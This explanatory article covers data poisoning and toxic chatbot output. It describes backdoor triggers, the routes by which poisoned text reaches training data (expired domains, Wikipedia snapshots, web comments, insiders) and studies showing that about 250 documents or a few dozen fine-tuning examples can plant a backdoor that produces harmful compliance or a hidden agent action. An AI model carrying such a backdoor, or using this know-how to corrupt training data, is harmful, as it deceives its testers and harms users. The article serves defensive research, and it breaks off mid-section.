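# Data poisoning and toxic output from AI models: how it happens, what it costs, and how it is detected and contained

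## What is data poisoning, and what counts as toxic output?

Data poisoning is the corruption of an AI model's training data so that the model's behaviour changes. Toxic output is any reply that can harm or distress people, including abuse, hate, threats, sexual harassment and dangerous advice. Data poisoning can cause toxic output. If a company trains a customer-service chatbot on text full of insults, whether a saboteur added them or nobody checked the text, the chatbot may start to insult customers.

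Data poisoning and toxic output can also occur separately. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), mentions poisoned coding assistants that suggest insecure code, which they can do in polite language. A chatbot trained on clean data can also become abusive because its operator gave it bad instructions.

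### How a language model learns, and from what

A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, learns by predicting how a text continues. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 2.30 when *p* is 0.1 and 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. The program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the penalty, then moves on to the next stretch of text.

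That penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, kind or planted. If a shop assistant in a training document answers a greeting with an insult, the update makes the model slightly more likely to produce insults after greetings. Ordinarily, the many documents with polite answers have a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

Data enters at several stages. Pretraining, the first and largest, uses mostly web text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights needs about 11 trillion tokens, far more than any staff could read. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller dataset, often of example conversations with good replies, to adapt it to a task or a style. The arithmetic is the same, but because there are far fewer examples, each one has more influence on the model.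 The provider, who trains the model, does some of the fine-tuning. The deployer, who puts the model in front of users, may do more, as when a shop fine-tunes a bought-in model on its own customer chats.

Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful replies. In one common method, people compare two or more replies to the same message and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the training program then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies get higher predicted scores. Because the data consists of judgements, someone could corrupt it without writing anything offensive, by consistently preferring the wrong reply. Vassilev and colleagues list this stage as a target of poisoning, since developers may deliberately gather such data from many people.

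Some providers also train later versions on users' conversations, so the public writes part of the training data. This is why Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot, appears in the literature on poisoning.

### One chatbot, spoiled three ways

Picture an online shop that sells teapots and fine-tunes a chatbot on conversations between its staff and its customers.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase or pattern, called the trigger. Suppose a disgruntled supplier slips invented conversations into the files a shop uses to train its chatbot. In each one, a customer mentions a discontinued blue teapot and the assistant replies that the customer has dreadful taste. After training, the chatbot insults customers who mention the teapot but answers questions about delivery or cracked lids politely. The manager who tries it out before launch also gets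 polite answers.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes such attacks with two functions. In a training example (*x*, *y*), *x* is the conversation so far and *y* is the reply. A trigger function *T* alters the input and a second function *L* alters the reply, so the model trains on (*T*(*x*), *L*(*y*)) instead. *T* can simply insert a word, or it can change the syntax of a sentence, in which case a reader may notice nothing odd. The review's measures include attack success rate, which is how reliably the attacker can bring out the planted behaviour, and clean performance, which is how closely the model matches an unpoisoned one on everything else. A backdoor that does well on both will pass an ordinary test. Vassilev and colleagues add that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users will come across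 it and grow suspicious.

Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to make a model toxic in general and has no trigger. This time the supplier plants sneering replies in conversations about everything the shop sells. The supplier changes only the answers, not the customers' messages, so *T* in the notation above is the identity. The trained chatbot gives sneering replies to some share of all customers. Because the attack can affect any customer, the shop will probably notice it within days.

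Incidental poisoning has the same effect without an attacker. Suppose the shop exports five years of old chats to train its chatbot, and nobody remembers that one December an exhausted temp answered half the complaints with sarcasm. The chatbot learns to be sarcastic. The training program treats these replies the same way as the supplier's sneers, because each example contains a message and a reply but not the motive behind the reply.

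If the temp handled only returns, the chatbot may be sarcastic only about returns. The accident will then look just like what Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning, an attack that changes a model's answers to a few chosen queries. Someone who can examine only the finished chatbot may be unable to tell sabotage from careless data handling, so the training files are a better place to look.

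### What researchers count as toxic, and how they measure it

Whether output is toxic depends on its meaning and setting as well as its words. A list of bad words could flag "This kettle will kill your old one stone dead", which is harmless, and miss "Someone on your budget might prefer the seconds bin", which is an insult. A threat is acceptable in a crime story that the user asked for, and a content moderator may need a slur explained. The maximum dose of a painkiller is routine information for a nurse but may be dangerous for a person in crisis. Researchers therefore have to define toxic output before they count it. Some count only abusive language, while others include dangerous advice and compliance with requests that the model should refuse, so percentages from studies with different definitions are not comparable.

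The basic measure of toxic output is the response toxicity rate, the percentage of test messages that receive a toxic reply. If 50 of 1,000 messages receive toxic replies, the rate is 5%. The rate depends heavily on the messages, so the same chatbot will have very different rates for polite questions and for provocations. A backdoor won't raise the rate unless the test messages include its trigger. Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same message may get a civil reply one time and a toxic one the next, and careful testers send each message several times.

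Since nobody wants to read hundreds of thousands of replies, a toxicity classifier usually does the scoring. This is a program that labels text as toxic or not, typically by giving it a number between 0 and 1 and applying a cut-off. Fendley and colleagues put the idea in general form as a function from a model's output to a value between 0 and 1, with the presence of an insult as their example. Two figures describe how good a classifier is. Recall is the share of toxic items it catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. The measured rate follows from them:

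measured rate = true rate × recall ÷ precision

In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 replies are toxic. A classifier with a recall of 80% catches 40 of them. If it also flags 2% of the 950 harmless replies, that adds 19 false alarms, so precision is 40 out of 59, about 68%, and the measured rate is 5.9%, close to the true 5%. Suppose an unpoisoned chatbot gives only two toxic replies in 1,000. Even if the same classifier catches both, it also raises about 20 false alarms, so the measured rate is 2.2% when the true rate is 0.2%. The poisoned chatbot gives toxic replies 25 times as often as the clean one, but its measured rate is less than three times as high.

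So a response toxicity rate means little without the rate for a comparable clean model, and a low rate means little until people have read the flagged replies. Many classifiers are now language models themselves. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such detectors are open to attack and may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor.

### Causes that leave the weights alone

Poisoning changes a model's weights, but a chatbot can also turn abusive because of something in its context, the text the model processes while composing a reply. The context may include the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's message), the conversation, retrieved documents and stored notes about the user. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses here to a design in which instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so text meant only as information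 can act as a command.

Jailbreaking is when a user deliberately prompts a model to get past the restrictions on its output. A customer who talks the teapot chatbot into writing an obscene limerick has jailbroken it, but the next customer still gets an ordinary answer. Prompt injection adds untrusted text to the operator's instructions to override them. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts the text somewhere the model will read it, such as a product review, and the user is often the victim.

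Many chatbots look things up in a document store before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Someone who plants a malicious page in that store can affect every customer whose question brings the page up. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a single document was enough to produce several kinds of bad behaviour. Assistants that keep notes between conversations have a similar weakness. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia explains that an attacker can plant a false fact or instruction once and the assistant may act on it weeks later. He adds that the technique is so far mainly the work of security researchers.

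Neither of these changes the model's weights, and deleting the page or the note removes the cause, but people call both "poisoning" and their effects last. A faulty system prompt can also cause toxic output, without an attacker or any training. If the shop's owner instructs the chatbot to be "brutally honest", it may call customers cheap. Faulty instructions also contributed to the antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025.

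This suggests first testing any toxic chatbot by running the same weights with an empty memory, no retrieved documents and a plain system prompt. If the abuse stops, the cause was probably in the context, and if it persists on ordinary questions, the cause is in the weights. The test can miss a backdoor, though, because a backdoor stays inactive without its trigger, which might have been in the text the tester removed.

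Poisoning can also plant a trigger that works as a universal jailbreak, as Vassilev and colleagues describe, so a reply that looks like the product of a clever prompt may come from corrupted training data. Conversely, if a provider trains on conversations from jailbroken sessions, behavior that first came from a prompt ends up in the model's weights.

### Where OWASP and NIST draw the line

The NIST taxonomy and the OWASP list of top risks for language-model applications shape how security teams use the word "poisoning". The current edition of the NIST taxonomy dates from March 2025. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its rankings of software flaws.

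The definitions differ first on motive. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, and it excludes failures without an adversary. The definition in OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* also refers to manipulated data, but the scenarios under it include toxic data that nobody filtered properly. The sarcastic temp therefore counts as a poisoning problem under OWASP's entry but not as an attack under NIST's definition.

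The second difference is in what gets corrupted. OWASP's definition covers pretraining data, fine-tuning data and embedding data, which is text converted into lists of numbers, commonly so that a system can search it. The definition can therefore include document stores, and OWASP's scenarios even list prompt injection as a means of poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues, in their NIST report, classify attacks by what the attacker controls. They call an attack data poisoning if the attacker controls training data, and indirect prompt injection if the attacker controls a resource that the model processes at run time, so they count poisoning a retrieval store as indirect prompt injection. They also treat model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, as a separate category, whereas OWASP combines it with data poisoning. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou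 and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research published up to May 2026, classifies the threats much as NIST does, with poisoning mainly in pretraining and fine-tuning, and injection and jailbreaking at deployment.

For tracing a toxic reply to its cause, the most useful definition of data poisoning follows OWASP on motive and NIST on mechanism. It ignores motive, because harmful text in the training data has the same effect whoever put it there, and it excludes bad documents in a retrieval store, because those need a different repair.

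OWASP has since moved somewhat closer to NIST. It released a new edition of its list on August 3, 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security vendor, the prompt-injection entry now covers injections that persist in an assistant's memory. Data and model poisoning has dropped from fourth place to fifth and now includes the subversion of fine-tuning. The ranking is a poor guide to how often poisoning happens, because three-quarters of the weight comes from practitioners' votes and the rest from 7,714 recorded incidents.

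## How does poisoned text get into training data?

To affect a model, poisoned text must end up in the files the model trains on. Few attackers can change those files directly, so most have to put the text somewhere a provider will later collect it. The routes into training data differ in who controls them and what an attacker needs before starting.

| Route | Who controls it | What an attacker must already have |
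|---|---|---|
| Crawled web pages | Site owners, the crawler's operator, and the provider that filters the crawl | A website, or a way to post on someone else's |
| Expired domains | Whoever currently pays for the domain | The registration fee, and a dataset that still links to the domain |
| Wiki pages | Volunteer editors, and the organisation that takes the snapshots | The ability to edit, and good timing |
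| Shared datasets | The maintainer and the hosting site | The maintainer's access, or a dataset that others will choose to download |
| Contractors and insiders | The provider or deployer, and any labelling firm it hires | A job, a contract or stolen credentials |
| Conversations with users | The provider or deployer that decides to train on chats | An account |

### Crawled web pages

Providers get most of their pretraining text from crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. Software extracts the text from each page and filters it, and the model trains on what is left. The simplest way for an attacker to get poisoned text into this data is to publish a page and wait for a crawler to save it.

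Poisoned text left online for crawlers to collect often goes uncollected. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked text from eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as sources of deliberately bad pages for AI crawlers. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl saved 564 distinct documents of this kind from three of the addresses and none from the other five. One of the five blocked AI crawlers, another returned only rate-limit messages, and a third never appeared in the archive.

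Getting poisoned text from the archive into a training set is even harder. One of the three captured sites was old enough to appear in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset that draws on Common Crawl. Two crawls had saved 36 of the site's pages, but when the researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls, they found only one of them.

Filters mostly check a document's form, so well-formed poison is more likely to pass. Zhang and colleagues collected code from a service that generates plausible but faulty programs. Human annotators found defects in 66.5% of a sample, but 93.6% of the service's code passed the filters of StarCoder2, a public pipeline for code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code.

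### Expired domains and briefly edited wiki pages

Until 2023, research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could alter the data, and found two ways to do it.

An attacker can poison a dataset that consists of links by buying expired domains. Some image datasets are too large or too legally awkward to distribute as files, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and choose what the old links return. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of captioned images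 each. Some domains in COYO-700M had already expired when it was released, because collecting the links had taken nearly a year.

The buyer of a domain cannot change the captions, and people who downloaded the images earlier are safe. To see how many people were still exposed, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains, logged the requests to them, and answered each with a "not found" message. They counted over 800 downloads in six months that a malicious owner could have poisoned.

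Poisoned text can get into training data through snapshots of Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but dataset builders work from periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia, which its operator makes on a predictable schedule. If a malicious edit is live when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in that copy permanently. Researchers estimated from edit records, without changing any article, that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Across the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They add that rate limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below these numbers.

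They also checked whether anyone had already used the domain trick. In the two image datasets they could check, one domain fitted the pattern, owned by a speculator who was serving advertisements. After they warned the maintainers, six of the affected datasets added digital fingerprints that show when an image has been swapped.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, while Common Crawl supplies about 97%. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore studied a route into the ordinary web: the comment sections under articles and blog posts. Their attacker owns no sites, has no access to any provider's systems and doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit. Their analysis, which they call HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that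 a planted comment reaches the final dataset:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The three factors are the chance that a page accepts comments, the chance that the comment remains after a crawler saves the page and software extracts its text, and the chance that the page then passes the filters. Site owners control the first, crawler operators and dataset builders the second, and model developers the third. The attacker has little or no direct control over any of them.

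For the first factor, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took saved copies of real pages, replaced the existing comments with their own question-and-answer texts, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the extraction software. The planted text remained in the extracted text in 71.9% of cases.

The third factor comes from Dolma 3's own filters, which work in three stages. Start with 1,000 pages whose extracted text still includes the planted comment. Rule-based checks on such things as length, symbols and repetition let 28.8% through, which leaves 288 pages. A filter for English lets through 40.4% of those, leaving 116. A program that scores the quality of text accepts 47.1% of the remainder, leaving 55. That is the 5.5% in the final calculation:

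0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

All three stages evaluate the whole page, and a short comment is a small part of it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned pages. When the researchers had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, the comments did not survive significantly more often.

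Graf and colleagues assume an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents, which earlier research found was enough to plant a backdoor. At a probability of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try to poison roughly 186,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.001345). The paper's introduction gives the probability as 0.15%, which would lower the number to about 167,000. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

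The figure of 186,000 is for an attacker who picks pages at random, and 96.6% of those pages have no comments. An attacker who targeted only pages with comment sections would need to successfully post about 6,300 comments, because roughly one in 25 gets through extraction and filtering. However, some of the 3.4% of pages with comments require an account to post. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only about 23% let people post without one. If those were the only usable pages, an attacker picking at random would need to try about 820,000 pages.

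The estimate also leaves out spam filters and human moderators, because the researchers tested posting only on copies of sites that they ran themselves, so the real chance of placing a comment is probably lower. The researchers used only one open data pipeline, and survival can vary widely between pipelines. When Zhang and colleagues ran one service's faulty prose through three public pipelines, the survival rate ranged from 0.1% to 50.8%. Commercial providers keep their filters private, so their equivalent of the 5.5% could be much higher or lower.

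Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted comments survive this step. Strings of random characters almost never did, while claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. When a harmful answer had a trigger attached, the answer survived in 70% of documents and the trigger in 6.7%, so paraphrasing may remove a backdoor's trigger but keep its toxic content.

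Advertisements fail at the second factor, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of sites, because Common Crawl saves a page before its scripts run, when most ad slots are empty. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million slots. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser so that the advertisements would appear. About three-quarters of the slots held a separate frame whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page, and so from the extraction software. A few slots contained readable text, but it was Google's filler links and stray code rather than advertisers' text.

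### Shared datasets, insiders and users' conversations

Most developers get at least some of their data from datasets that others have prepared, so they also download any poison in them. Smaller datasets are often selected from larger ones, as Carlini and colleagues saw with the LAION image sets, so a poisoned item can spread to datasets whose makers never visited the original page. Their proposed defences assume that maintainers are honest and that nobody has broken into the list itself. An attacker who is a maintainer, or who has a maintainer's password, can poison the dataset without using any of the methods above. Other attackers can publish their own dataset and hope that people use it. Ordinary filters won't help much. When Zhang and colleagues ran three published sets of poisoned examples through such filters, the poisoned versions passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the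 clean ones.

Contractors and employees who write example conversations and judge replies for fine-tuning and safety training can add poisoned data directly, without relying on a web crawler to collect it. Zhang and colleagues tested three poisoned datasets, one of which consisted of preference judgements designed to plant a jailbreak. Researchers made that dataset, though, and there is little public evidence of a contractor doing the same to a real product.

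Users need the least access to poison training data. If the teapot shop trains its chatbot on customer chats, a customer controls only one side of the conversation but can provoke abusive replies, which the chatbot is then trained to imitate. If the shop also trains on ratings, the customer can mark those replies as helpful. A single customer has little influence on a large provider's data but much more on a small shop's. The shop can prevent this by not training on chats, or reduce the risk by having staff read them first.

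### Who has a motive

Some people plant poisoned text for amusement. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) describes how Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, gave users information about a non-existent cat that wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese. AI Overviews draws on live search results, so a joke page can influence a summary without being in the model's training data.

Propagandists work on a larger scale. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model whose developers filter out Russian state propaganda, says the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood training data than to reach readers. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, calls the network "almost certainly"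 an attempt to shape chatbots' answers and reports its content in Common Crawl. The American Sunlight Project, which named the tactic "LLM grooming", was more cautious in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and wrote of a "potential intent". The evidence for intent is indirect, based on what the sites publish and how few people seem to read them.

A company could gain from comments that teach chatbots to recommend its products over a rival's. Graf and colleagues wrote fake comments favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna, and found that small models trained on them tended to favour the same companies. They report no case of a real company using such comments.

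The protest movement is the best-documented group because it recruits in public. Some members object to companies training on their work without permission, and others think AI is dangerous. Its best-known text project, Poison Fountain, appeared around the start of 2026 and supplies website owners with faulty code and false statements to feed to crawlers. Futurism quoted the project's website that January: "We want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." One unnamed source told The Register that the organisers work at major US AI companies. If so, they would be insiders with a motive, but the project itself uses the open web.

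The movement is smaller than its publicity suggests. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 Reddit posts and found 3,312 that described action against AI. Only 151 of these (4.6%) were about data poisoning, while many more were about altering images so that models cannot learn from them. On Poison Fountain's forum, one developer wrote 53.6% of the posts whose author is known.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether data poisoning is legitimate. Tanner, Vered and Cadman (2026), in *In the face of rampant AI*, an essay that SoylentNews reposted, compare it to sabotage in past labour disputes and suggest that it may count as civil disobedience. They also warn that computer-misuse laws may apply. Wilkowski doubts that it works as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage. Bad information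 may hurt specialised models in hospitals and banks more than the big chatbots, because the specialised models often train on narrower data with fewer checks.

The movement is relevant to toxic output mainly as a test of whether poisoned text can reach training data this way. Poison Fountain's text contains wrong facts and broken code, so a model that learned from it would more likely become unreliable than abusive. Someone who wanted to spread abuse could use the same channels, but filters that let broken code through might still catch insults.

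### Has any of this changed a commercial model?

No public evidence shows that a deliberate campaign has changed the weights of a commercial model. Zhang and colleagues found only 14 documents from Poison Fountain in Common Crawl, and they trained no models on the text they traced. The count is a minimum, because the service writes new text for every request and sites that use it without saying so publicly are hard to find. Providers do not publish what their own crawlers collect. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found chatbots citing the network's sites as sources, but a chatbot that searches the web can cite a page it never trained on. DFRLab has since reported further signs that models have absorbed the network's content.

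The strongest evidence of influence on commercial models concerns state media text that reached training data without an attack. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had reached the dataset through copies on other sites. State media from other countries also appears in training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million state-media articles in the FineWeb collections, where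 they make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

To test whether commercial models had trained on such material, Waight and colleagues gave them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state's news. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, a model with public weights, on different sets of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80% of the time the model answered more favourably about China's government than the original did. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages.

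Commercial models show the pattern this experiment would predict. On the companion website, Waight and colleagues report that human raters who did not know which answer was which found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. The link to state media is still an inference, because nobody outside the companies can remove the state's articles and retrain the model. People who write in Chinese may also be more positive about China. The researchers accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence fits all six best. They believe the effect has so far been unintended, which would make it closer to incidental poisoning than to an attack. They measured political favour, not abuse or dangerous advice.

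Messing, one of the co-authors, repeated the tests on current models, which completed the state's phrases far more often than the older ones did. Across 38 countries, the less free the press, the more the models' local-language answers favoured the government compared with their English ones, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

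## How few poisoned examples are needed, and do their effects survive later training?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues, is the source of the 250-document figure that Graf and colleagues used to estimate how many pages an attacker must reach. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share soon becomes an implausible amount. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the attacker's work stays the same however large the model is.

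### 250 documents at every model size

The researchers, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for getting the best model from a given computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of size and data with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They repeated every version three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

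The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger. To test for it, the researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log *p* penalty, so a text whose tokens each had a probability of 1% has a perplexity of 100, and random text has a high perplexity. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 at the end of training in all four model sizes, but with 100 documents the backdoor did not reliably form at any size. The two largest models began writing gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which fits the failure of the runs with only 100.

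The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion tokens of training text, a share more than 20 times as large, and the backdoor worked about as well.

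Souly and colleagues tested whether poisoning made these 72 models produce gibberish rather than insults, because they could measure gibberish directly in a pretrained model, without further training. Anthropic wrote in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that bypassing a model's safety guardrails had already proved harder than producing gibberish.

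### Why the count matters more than the share

One possible explanation is that clean text dilutes the poison, but larger models learn from fewer examples, so the two effects cancel out. However, within a single model size, increasing the clean text fourfold, from half to double the usual amount, made little difference to the number of poisoned documents needed. Dilution was therefore weak, which counts against this being the full explanation.

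The training penalty may explain this. A clean document mostly changes the model's predictions for situations like the ones it contains. The trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so clean documents barely weaken the link between the trigger and the gibberish. If the teapot shop's chatbot has learned to insult customers who mention a discontinued blue teapot, ten thousand polite conversations about delivery times will do little to correct it. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and some of their backdoors did fade with enough clean text.

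They did check that the pattern holds for a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-weight model from its halfway point, which was possible because the model belongs to Pythia, an open family whose developers published intermediate versions. They varied the poisoned share of the new data from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, whatever the share. But when they packed many poisoned examples into one batch, the group of examples used for a single adjustment of the weights, the model needed more of them. This may be because success depends on the number of adjustments that include some poison.

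Experiments by Graf and colleagues with brand-favouring comments suggest the same, although the researchers set the amount of poison as a share of the training data. Their models had 65 million to 1.3 billion weights and trained on about 40 tokens per weight. The score was how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's brand than to the same sentence with the brand names swapped. Clean models scored 52% to 55%. A 709-million-weight model with 0.001% poison trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens, and its score rose by 11.1 points. A 65-million-weight model with 0.01% poison trained on about 260,000, and its score rose by 9.5 points. The two models had similar counts of poisoned tokens and similar rises, although the shares differed tenfold. With ten times as much poison in each model, the rises were 17.6 and 18.6 points.

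Those comments had no trigger, but web pages that compare Citroën with Renault are rare, so here too the clean text seldom contradicted the poison. In indiscriminate poisoning, however, an attacker who wants a model to be rude about everything has to outweigh every polite exchange in the dataset, so the poisoned share of the data ought to matter.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied something closer to this: how much worse a model predicts clean text when part of its pretraining data is corrupt and there is no trigger. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

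Δ ≈ *C* ε^*a*

Here *C* is a constant and *a* sets how steeply the damage grows. By a simple argument, *a* should be 2. A small share of poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε. The loss on clean text is at its minimum before the shift, so it is flat there and rises only with the square of the shift. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, changed during training, and increased with model size.

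To explain this, Halder and colleagues built a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the information. For one setting of that model, their formulas give an exponent of 1.33 when data is plentiful and 0.6 when the amount of data only keeps pace with the number of weights. With an exponent of 0.6, cutting the poison to a tenth still leaves about a quarter of the damage. The researchers used larger poisoned shares than backdoor researchers do and measured prediction quality, so it is only an inference that general abusiveness would also grow with the share.

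### Harmful compliance through fine-tuning

Researchers have tested toxic output directly in fine-tuning experiments. Souly and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already refuses harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful questions paired with refusals, and poisoned examples, which paired a harmful question containing a trigger with a harmful answer. They always used as many refusals as poisoned examples and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A second language model judged whether each reply complied.

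The number of poisoned examples again decided the result, and a hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed it. The researchers fitted a formula to the success rate, where *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, the backdoor reaches an 80% success rate with about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 (3%) and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000 (0.034%). Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact numbers are unreliable outside the range they tested.

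The backdoor was also well hidden. One model, whose 1,000 training examples included 100 poisoned ones, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that did not. It refused 93% of harmful requests that contained a phrase resembling the trigger.

They repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public fine-tuning service. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the dataset, although the model needed more of them than Llama did. They could not establish why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models. In a version with the German-switching backdoor, success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, made more difference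 than the clean data. The highest rate needed only 20 poisoned examples, while the lowest needed 90.

Newer models behave much the same way. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught refusal. With 90 of the refusal examples poisoned (2% of them, and less than 0.4% of the whole set), the attack succeeded on more than 90% of prompts with the trigger and close to 0% of those without it.

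These figures do not apply to every behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026), by Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, tested a backdoor that triggers a hidden harmful action by a software agent, a program in which a model carries out tasks with tools. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. It never worked with fewer than 750, even when they made up 49% of the data. However, when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model usually began to misbehave on ordinary requests too, which would reveal the backdoor.

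Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights on partly poisoned data, and the larger models learned harmful behaviour from less exposure. This is consistent with the number of poisoned examples needed staying nearly constant across model sizes, if larger models learn quickly enough to offset any dilution from their extra clean data.

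A mostly clean dataset would therefore not protect the teapot shop. If 100 of its 20,000 training conversations were poisoned, the results for Llama and Qwen3 suggest that the backdoor would very likely work, even though 99.5% of the conversations were clean.

### What later training removes

Poison in pretraining data also has to survive fine-tuning and safety training, which usually use better-checked data. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, was the first study to test whether it does.

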